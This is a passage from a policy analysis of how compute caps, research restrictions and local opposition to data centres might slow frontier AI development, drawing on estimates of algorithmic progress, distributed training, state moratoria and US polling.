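It is hard to judge how much intelligence agencies would add, since their abilities are mostly secret, but some of their methods have obvious limits. Sensors that detect vibration from cooling equipment must be close to the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a country. Intercepting internet traffic would reveal little, because most of the data that chips exchange during training never leaves the building. Agencies could also track where leading AI researchers work, as two of the eight proposals suggest,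 though many innocent researchers would object.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss what should happen once an authority finds a hidden site. If a private domestic company owns the site, police could seize the chips within hours. Recovering a finished model would be harder, because the developer could already have copied it to other computers.

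## How long before better methods defeat a hardware limit?

A developer who hides 1,000 H100s can train a better model each year without buying another chip, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. They usually call this algorithmic progress, though it also includes better training data. They express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. At 3× a year, a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 FLOP in two years.

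As training methods improve, a fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models every year. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls by an estimated factor of about 3 to 60 each year. A 10^24 FLOP cap would therefore block models as capable as Grok 4 for more than five years at the slowest estimated rate, but for eighteen months at the fastest.

### How fast are the methods improving?

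The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on the same few collections of text, and fitted an equation in which a model's prediction error depends on its number of parameters, amount of training data and date. A newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and data, and the size of this advantage gives the rate of progress. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months. This means efficiency improved 2.7× a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8× to 6.3×), which people usually round up to 3×. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of data.

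*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses test results to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. It combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and assumes that C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much the score rises with each unit of ln F, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The paper estimates k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

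The weak point is k, which the researchers could estimate only from model families whose developer had used one recipe at several sizes. They had enough data for just three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with 12 models in total. The estimate is 4× a year using Llama 2 alone and 20× using Llama 3.1 alone. The full range is 1× to 50×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, gives the highest estimate. For each of several levels on a capability index, he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by about 60 in an average that gives more weight to the levels he trusts most. Scher's best guess is 20, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

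Scher measures how quickly others can reproduce a capability once somebody has it, including by learning from published methods and training on the first model's output. His results for single capability levels vary widely, from 2× to 30,000× a year. At one level, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week later with far less compute, because Grok 3 was inefficient and not because methods had improved that much in a week. A critic argued that a few such inefficient models explained the whole result, but withdrew the claim after Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 and still got 16× and 44×. The critic then forecast a fall of about 13× over the following year, so their estimates were closer than they had seemed.

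Anson Ho, who led the work behind both the 3× and the 6× figures, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is now 10× a year when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Scher's higher rates are relevant if a dangerous model already exists and a smaller developer wants to match it. If nobody has built one yet, developers have no such model to learn from, so the lower rates are probably a better guide.

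### How long a cap would last

If a capability takes C FLOP today, the cap is T FLOP, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then the cap blocks the capability for ln(C/T)/ln(g) years. The table applies this formula to a model as capable as Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Compute available for training | 3× a year | 6× | 16× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (threshold in California and New York) | 1.5 years | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
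| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP (16 H100s for a year) | 7.1 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10^22 FLOP (unrestricted under MIRI's treaty) | 9.8 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP (a gaming computer for a year) | 11.3 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

MIRI most fears models more dangerous than Grok 4. If training such a model took 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, MIRI's cap would hold for 8.4 years if methods became 3× more efficient each year, and for a little over two years at 60×. Each tenfold increase in the compute needed today would add about two years at 3× but only seven months at 60×.

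### Why the calculation may mislead

The formula assumes that progress continues at the same rate under a cap, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. By Ho's account of the results, the modern transformer needed about 6 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the transformer itself and a better balance between a model's size and its training data.

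If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from a couple of old inventions whose benefits grew as developers used more compute. A cap would end that growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which capabilities stagnate once compute stops increasing, but it adds that researchers might respond by getting better at small runs. The experiments are also weak evidence for such a large claim, because none used more than 10^18 FLOP and the figure for 10^23 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

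Small developers may also lack the best methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold while frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. A group that relied on published methods might therefore be years behind what the rates in the table imply, unless it hired someone who knew the unpublished ones.

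These findings suggest that a cap would last longer than the table implies. It could also fail sooner, mainly because AI systems may take over AI research. Ho thinks the need for compute would probably prevent an explosion in software progress, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a year if AI research is automated. At that rate, MIRI's cap would hold back a Grok 4-sized capability for six or seven months.

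### Cheaper chips and gaming computers

Faster chips let more people afford to exceed a cap on total FLOP, even though the cap doesn't change. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites a rise of about 1.3× a year in the training compute a dollar buys. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run rise at about 1.5× a year. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000. In ten years it would cost about $50,000 at the lower rate and $12,000 at the higher.

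Methods improve 3× a year and chips 1.3×, and these gains multiply, so the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 each year. At this rate, a model that costs $350 million to train today would cost $1 million in a little over four years.

MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters counts processing power, so a group could not get around it by buying newer chips. But the limit would become harder to apply as consumer hardware improves. If the processing power of gaming computers at a given price grows 1.3× a year, the successors to those that now have a tenth to a third of an H100's capacity will match an H100 in four to nine years, and a room with 17 of them will exceed the limit. A government would then have to inspect gaming cafés and school computer rooms or raise the limit.

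### More training afterwards, and longer answers

Post-training can make a finished model more capable with little compute. Researchers know least about how fast it is improving, because few developers publish how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

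Reasoning models also use more compute every time they answer. A cap on training compute doesn't limit this use, so a developer can partly make up for a smaller training run by letting the model work longer on each answer. Scher compares two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B was released, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model wrote much longer answers, which made it more expensive to run.

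Whether that expense protects anyone depends on the task. Scher cites an experiment in which language models developed working exploits for about $24 each, which any criminal could pay. Automating AI research would presumably take far more computing. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous uses need that much computing, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. Unlike MIRI's cap, Aguirre's proposed speed limit would also apply to running models.

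### Training over the internet

A developer could also avoid a limit on cluster size by dividing one training run among many small sites. Each site works alone for a while and then sends a compressed summary of its changes to the model, instead of exchanging data constantly.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes what appears to be the largest such run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text) over ordinary internet connections. Participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold and could join or leave at any time. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so this run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half of MIRI's cap and a thousandth of the figure for Grok 4.

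Each participant used eight Nvidia B200 chips, which count as about 18 H100-equivalents. That is just above MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so every one of those sites would already have required monitoring.

*Agora* (2026) reports a smaller run on less powerful hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, with help from a few computers that the organisers ran. The run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to need official permission under MIRI's treaty. The organisers divided the model among the participants so that none of them ever held all of it, which means police could not recover the model by seizing one contributor's computer.

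Distributed training is less alarming at the scale of frontier models. Sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so even with perfect coordination, a group would need five sites of that size to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year and 2,500 to match Grok 4. Five sites are easy to hide, but somebody would probably reveal a project with 2,500. Investigators could also join any run that is open to the public.

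Barnett suggests responding by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips allowed, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. Watching traffic will become less useful as developers learn to send less of it.

### Copying a model instead of training one

A small developer can skip most of this by downloading somebody else's model. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte. Thirteen H100s or eight H200s have enough memory to hold that, so MIRI's rules would let a group run such a model without monitoring. An ordinary gaming computer can run only smaller models.

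Distillation passes on a model's capabilities even when its developer keeps the parameters secret. It works by training a smaller "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher". Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. He suspects that distillation also helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months.

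Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Estimates of training compute usually count the student's training but not the teacher's, so distillation makes methods appear to improve faster than they do. It can spread the capabilities of the most advanced models with very little compute, but it can't produce capabilities beyond theirs. A cap on training compute would therefore work better if adopted before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model is public, limiting training does little, and a government would have to control the much smaller clusters that can run it.

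### Does the frontier stay ahead?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the most hopeful answer to this problem. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, so many more people could do it. But the same improvements meant that anyone who could still spend $1,000, or $1 million, could train a better model than before, so large developers tend to keep their lead and meet dangerous capabilities first. Governments that watch these developers get some warning, and the companies can use their better models to find and fix weaknesses before others exploit them.

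Pilz and colleagues admit that this works only for a time, and less well in some fields than in others. Leaders lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. A better model may also help little if attack is much easier than defence, which could be true of biological weapons.

Their argument supports watching the largest developers more than it supports capping them. A cap stops the leaders from using better methods to train ever larger models, but it lets everyone else catch up. Under MIRI's cap, OpenAI and a start-up with $700,000 could each train models up to the same size. OpenAI would keep its existing models and its better unpublished methods, but it would lose its advantage in compute for a single training run.

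A cap that lasts a few years could be worth having if people used the time well. Samar Ansari's review implies that developing secure meters for chips and installing enough of them would take five and a half to eight years. MIRI's cap would hold back a Grok 4-sized capability for about that long if methods improved at the slowest estimated rate. If they improved 16× a year, the cap would fail before the meters were in place. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and a fixed hardware limit would not last nearly that long on any of these estimates.

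### Do discoveries need large experiments?

A hardware cap would slow the discovery of methods that could defeat it if finding them required huge clusters. Barnett, who works at MIRI, tested whether it does in a 2025 paper. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original experiments took. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of them. The transformer, probably the most important of them, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could now perform in a little over a day.

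He concluded that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among innovations that took significant compute, the amount needed rose about 2.5× a year. If that continued, the typical one would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a cap as low as MIRI's would start to restrict this research.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. That checking matters because many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Ho. But a developer under a 10^24 FLOP cap doesn't need to know what works at 10^26. Researchers short of compute would also choose experiments that use less of it and look for methods that suit small models, which are the methods that would weaken a cap.

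### MIRI's case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think a lasting halt is impossible without it. Even if better methods cut the compute needed only threefold each year, they argue, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip in two and a half years. Progress can also jump with little warning. The transformer alone cut the compute required by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. Someone might also find a very different approach that needs far less compute.

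Their treaty would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the limits harder to enforce, including work on distributed training. It would exempt work on specialised systems. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The case for the restriction is logically sound, but enforcing it looks very difficult. Barnett's results show that half the useful discoveries could have been made with eight chips, so there is often no large site to find. Researchers may move to countries that don't cooperate, and armies may refuse to let inspectors into classified laboratories, as Barnett acknowledges. Tracking researchers would also achieve little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

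The ban's scope would also be hard to define. If Ho is right that much of the progress comes from better data, regulators would have to police the people who select and write training examples as well as those who design algorithms. Many methods that make a chatbot cheaper to train would also help a hospital train a diagnostic model.

The limits would also reduce freedom, because governments would question scientists about their work and could use the same powers against critics. Scher and colleagues reply that private companies racing to superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously, and that narrow rules and shared international control could limit abuse. Their reply will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is a serious near-term possibility.

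A ban on research into better methods might slow a private developer more than a state, even if some people carried on in secret. Small groups depend heavily on published methods, and companies and universities would stop publishing forbidden work. But a ban could not withdraw what researchers have already published, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

### Lowering the cap

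A government unwilling to restrict research could lower its cap as methods improved. To hold capability constant, it would have to lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 in about four years if methods improved 3× a year, or in about two and a half years at 6×. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000 today, so by then the rule would cover many universities and small businesses. By contrast, the United States raised its export thresholds for supercomputers as ordinary computers became faster.

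Each time regulators lowered the cap, violations would also become harder to find, because smaller training runs fit in smaller sites and satellites already struggle to detect sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips. Regulators would also need to know how far to lower the cap, but the best estimates of how fast methods improve range from 2× to 50× a year. If they assumed 3× and the true rate was 10×, after three years the cap would allow models as capable as those they had expected to require 37 times as much compute.

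Barnett would prefer governments to act before the cap has to come down so far. He suggests offering small buyers access to AI chips through the cloud and limiting direct sales to them. Most start-ups already use the cloud, so the policy would change little for them. Fewer chips would end up in places where nobody can find them, although the policy would do nothing about the gaming computers.

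## Can opposition to data centres slow AI development?

Local people can contest a frontier company's gigawatt data centre because, unlike a gaming computer, it needs planning permission and other permits, as well as land, water and a power supply. From January to March 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data centre projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), a summary by a research firm that tracks these disputes.

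### How a town or a state can stop a data centre

Local councils control zoning, the rules on what an owner may build on a piece of land. In February, the council in New Brunswick, New Jersey, removed data centres from the permitted uses of one site, less than two weeks after a proposal to build one there became public. Jefferson Public Radio's *AI Data Center Backlash Goes Local* (2026) describes the project as small by industry standards, at 27,000 square feet (about 2,500 square metres). That is enough floor space for 10,000 H100 chips.

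States issue other permits, such as those for air pollution and construction stormwater. Grid operators decide when a large customer may connect. New power lines can also provoke opposition. In Coweta County, Georgia, opposition to one data centre surged after the power company moved to take about 300 properties by eminent domain for a transmission line.

Regulators can also raise the price of electricity for data centres, or make them pay for the grid upgrades they need. In July, a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require data centres to pay for those upgrades. The bill would make some projects less profitable but would not forbid any.

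Opponents can challenge a permit in court, and developers can sue too. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects approvals a developer already holds ("vested rights") from later local restrictions. Opponents are therefore most likely to succeed before a project is approved.

### What do opponents object to?

In a Gallup poll, 71 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, mainly because of the water and power it would use. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, says residents almost always bring up utility bills and data centres. Other common complaints are noise, the loss of farmland, and air pollution from the gas turbines that power some sites. In Memphis, Black-led groups campaigned against pollution from xAI's data centre.

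Few objections to data centres concern dangerous AI. On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists measures on size, electricity use, zoning and tax incentives, but none on what the computers inside may do. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that data centres meet the same opposition as solar farms and blocks of flats.

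People's reasons for opposing data centres matter because a developer can often address them without changing its AI. New York's government suggests that host communities should get $1 million in benefits for each megawatt a data centre demands, or $50 million for a 50-megawatt site. Allowing for cooling, 50 megawatts could power about 30,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $1 billion at their release price. The payment would add about 5 per cent to that cost.

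The industry also disputes many of the complaints. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) calls fears about water and energy use "disproven", though residents near some sites have reported low water pressure. If cleaner power and fairer bills satisfied residents, opposition to data centres would fade whether or not AI had become safer.

### Counting blocked projects

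Data Center Watch combines blocked and delayed projects in its headline total, so a project that starts six months late counts at its full value, just as an abandoned one does. The firm sells the project-level data that would let outsiders separate delayed projects from blocked ones. Jefferson Public Radio overstates the result when it says American towns "stopped" $130 billion of construction, although it later says some projects were only delayed.

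The total for the second quarter was about half as large, at 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The number of opposition groups had risen from 396 to 833 by the end of March, but a later count found only 843. Neither the smaller total nor the slower growth in groups proves that the movement has peaked. Protesters held 142 demonstrations across 42 states in one weekend in July. Some communities now seek moratoria, or temporary legal halts, before any developer applies for a permit, and a project that is never proposed because of a moratorium can't be counted as blocked.

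*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. The doubling of cancellations is a better sign that opponents are winning than the dollar total, because a cancelled project is much less likely to return than a delayed one.

Opposition is also only one reason that projects run late. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 data centres that developers planned to finish in 2026, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts. It expected 30 to 50 per cent of them to be delayed, and some of those might never open. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists opposition among the causes, along with shortages of power and grid equipment. If a developer is already waiting for a transformer, opposition from a local council may not delay the project any further.

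Estimates of local restrictions also differ. Jefferson Public Radio reports more than 300 local bans or moratoria, while ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) counts more than 500 counties and municipalities that restricted or banned data centres in 2026. ABI's category is broader because it includes restrictions, which may only limit a site's size or noise.

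Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of the 41 November ballot contests. Bonatesta's list of the measures contains five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria, and nine of the measures were not binding. That is more modest than the account in Mother Jones, which says the votes banned data centres or halted every planned facility in the municipalities concerned.

### New York's order and New York's bill

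New York has one data centre moratorium in force and a stricter one waiting for the governor's signature, and news reports often confuse them. The legislature passed the stricter one, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, in June. It would impose a one-year halt on new permits for data centres with a peak load above 20 megawatts, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. It would also make data centres generate their own energy, some of it from renewable sources.

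New York Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" in May, but on 14 July she signed Executive Order 62, which pauses state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Projects that already have permits can go ahead, according to Engadget's *New York enacts first US ban on data center construction*. As of 23 November, Hochul had not signed or vetoed the legislature's bill and had until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

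The large AI companies can evidently accept the order. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, said in July that twelve months was "far too long". By October its president called Hochul's position "pretty moderate" and preferred it to the bill, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

New York is also a small part of the American market. The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of requests to connect to the state's grid, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). That is about 4 per cent of the 276 gigawatts that ABI Research says developers plan nationwide.

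Neither threshold would prevent large training runs. A new site just below 50 megawatts could hold about 30,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, these would reach 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed cap, in a day and 10^26 FLOP in about three months. A site just below 20 megawatts would take two and a half days to reach the cap and eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### Texas stops the grid queue

Texas matters far more to AI developers. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to join the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). In response, the grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first group study of large new connections and stopped giving data centres that use 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres as well.

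The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, and some reports said that Texas had ended its freeze. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* calls this "only half right", because by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT must deliver its reports by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. Abbott lost re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

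| Measure | Sites affected | What it halts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | 50 MW or more | State environmental permits | In force since July 2026, for up to a year |
| New York bill | Above 20 MW | New permits, for a year | Awaiting the governor's decision |
| Texas grid pause | 75 MW or more | Approval to switch on | No sign of an end by 28 November |
| Texas permit pause | Data centres seeking state environmental permits | Those permits | Ended in November after about eight weeks |

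The queue to connect to the Texas grid shows how inflated plans for data centres can be. In August it held more than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres, with a potential demand of over 474 gigawatts. Record demand on the whole grid is a little over 90 gigawatts. When ERCOT, the grid operator, sorted the requests in September, it excluded 373 projects with a demand of 302 gigawatts from its study. Developers often apply in several places before they choose one, so a proposal that opponents defeat may be one that nobody was going to build.

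### Elsewhere in America, and in Europe

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium. The main weakness of state pauses is that developers can move to another state, which a national moratorium would prevent. President Trump strongly opposes such limits and has said that communities that resist data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

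States have struggled to pass even modest measures. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. According to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026), talks on an Illinois bill about data centres' water and energy use broke down in the autumn, and the bill's sponsor said "everything" remained to be settled. Cities can act faster. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) describes how Seattle adopted a moratorium within months of news that four companies wanted to build at least five large data centres there.

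More state pauses are likely. In nine states, the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised one, and those states account for 41 per cent of planned American data-centre capacity, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More* (2026).

Pauses in Europe began earlier and affected two of its main data centre hubs. Amsterdam halted new data centres for about a year in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin in the early 2020s.

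### How much AI computing has this prevented?

In the first half of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed data centre projects worth about $198 billion. Industrial Info Resources (2026) lists 2,441 American data centres due to start construction between 2026 and the end of 2028, worth $2.48 trillion. The blocked and delayed projects amount to about 5 per cent of that list by number and 8 per cent by value. At this pace, opponents would block or delay the equivalent of nearly half the list by value over three years. But many delayed projects will go ahead, and developers will propose new ones.

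Opponents blocked or delayed $68 billion of data centre projects in the second quarter, more than the $49.3 billion of capital investment in American data centres that Industrial Info Resources reports for the same three months. But spending on those projects would have been spread over years. The opposition looks weaker beside the $745 billion that the big cloud companies expect to spend in 2026, though that figure includes chips and sites abroad.

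Satellite images give a more direct measure. Cleanview used them to estimate that developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in the third quarter, 28 per cent less than in the second but still the third-highest quarterly total on record. Construction recovered in October, when developers started 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record. One of October's largest new projects was a 450-megawatt building for Microsoft in Abilene, Texas. The state had paused environmental permits and grid approvals, but the developer presumably already had the approvals it needed to start.

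About 58 gigawatts of data centre capacity are under construction in the United States, almost as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating. Some of this is for ordinary computing, but if all of it were for AI and a third of the power went to cooling and other overheads, the rest could run about 30 million H100s, roughly the present American stock. ABI Research, which puts the figure under construction at 70 gigawatts, expects most of these projects to go ahead and construction to slow sharply from 2027. Since a large site takes about two years to build, developers would feel most of the shortage from 2029.

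Suppose opposition left a frontier developer with half the compute it would otherwise have had. If training methods improve threefold a year, the developer would make up the loss in less than eight months. A lasting halt to construction would have a much bigger effect. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for more than half of the combined growth from compute and better methods. To end that growth, opponents would need to stop most large projects, including those in other countries, for years.

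### Where the projects go

A developer that loses a vote in one town can try another. This is easier for training than for inference, because a training cluster doesn't need to be near its users. ABI Research expects inference to move into city sites and buildings that already have permits, while large training clusters go to remote campuses with their own power, to federal land, and to the Nordic countries, Canada and the Gulf. If so, opposition would displace the largest training runs more easily than prevent them. However, ABI Research sells advice to suppliers worried about such a shift, and its forecast doesn't document particular projects that moved.

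European figures fit the forecast but do not show what caused the change. According to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026), the Nordic countries' share of the European market rose from under 10 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026. The share of the five older hubs, which include Amsterdam and Dublin, fell to 23 per cent. TechRadar describes these as shares of Europe's data centres, but such a fast change makes sense only if the figures cover new leases. Restrictions in the older hubs may have pushed some customers north, though cheap power and a cold climate would attract them anyway.

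New York's order probably affects a 500-megawatt project in Genesee County, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). If the developer builds the same capacity in Ohio or Norway instead, New York will have protected its own water and grid without reducing the world's supply of AI computing.

### Does scarcity favour the largest companies?

Opposition to data centres can probably slow AI development, at least among companies that need big sites. National Law Review reports early signs that operating data centres and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable, because they face less new competition and can charge higher rents. The companies that own most of the world's AI chips also own many of these sites. They can afford their own power stations and grid upgrades, which new rules increasingly require.

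Opposition to data centres would raise prices for a start-up that rents its chips. The share of data-centre space standing empty worldwide has almost halved in a year, according to figures from the consultancy DatacenterHawk reported by TechRadar. Neoclouds, which serve many smaller AI developers, are paying more than the largest cloud companies to get space quickly, and will presumably pass on some of the cost.

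Most opponents of data centres are campaigning against the power of large technology companies, which a shortage of sites would probably increase. They might welcome a shortage if they wanted fewer companies at the frontier, since a regulator can watch five developers more easily than fifty.

### Existing clusters and small developers

Stopping the construction of new data centres would not affect the chips already in use. Colossus 2, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days and complete a run of 10^28 FLOP, ten times Aguirre's proposed cap, in just over six months. Owners can also do more computing with the same power supply by putting newer chips into old buildings.

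A moratorium would hardly affect small developers. Sixteen H100 GPUs draw about 20 kilowatts, while New York's order applies only to data centres of 50 megawatts or more, about 2,500 times as much. Even Seattle's moratorium is aimed at large facilities, not at a few servers in an office. A group that wanted to modify an open-weight model for a dangerous purpose could still do so in any city with a moratorium.

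Opposition could still help governments enforce other limits, because it prompts officials to assess data centres, and they have to find out about a data centre to assess it. By early November, ERCOT had received answers from 93 per cent of the 465 projects it asked about their effects on local communities. Governments could use lists of such projects to start a register of AI chips. But opposition also encourages developers to generate their own power at remote sites, where no grid operator needs to know about them.

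## Can public pressure produce limits on AI itself?

Campaigners need a law to limit what developers do with the chips they already have. First, enough people have to be worried enough about AI to vote or campaign on it that politicians take notice. Then someone has to write a bill, a legislature has to pass it, a president or governor usually has to sign it, and an agency has to enforce it.

Americans took the first step years ago, but most proposals for national limits have gone no further than bills that Congress has not passed. The proposed caps on training compute have not become bills, since MIRI's is in a draft treaty and Aguirre's is in an essay.

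### What people tell pollsters

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll of American adults published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Gallup also included this trade-off in its question and got a similar result. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent would prefer faster development.

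Support for a halt depends heavily on how pollsters ask. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose slowing down. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. But nearly three-quarters in the same survey supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many respondents must have supported both. Quinnipiac's 30 per cent is a better guide to how many people prefer a halt to a slowdown, because its respondents had to choose between them.

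An indefinite halt is even less popular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely. The table adds two more polls, one from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which Labow wrote for the research centre AP-NORC, and one from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
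| Quinnipiac University | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Which of four options should US AI companies follow? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Labow for AP-NORC | US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| CBS News and YouGov | 2,051 US adults, 16–18 September 2026 | What should happen to the pace of AI development? | Slow it down, but very few would stop it |
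| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, published October 2025 | Support for an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |

None of these questions is about a limit on compute. Independent safety standards, the most popular measure, would let a company train a model of any size if the model passed the tests.

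The concern was already widespread in 2023, when 72 per cent of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Frontier training compute has since grown many times over. Congress has had three years to pass a limit and has not done so, which suggests that majority opinion alone is not enough to produce one.

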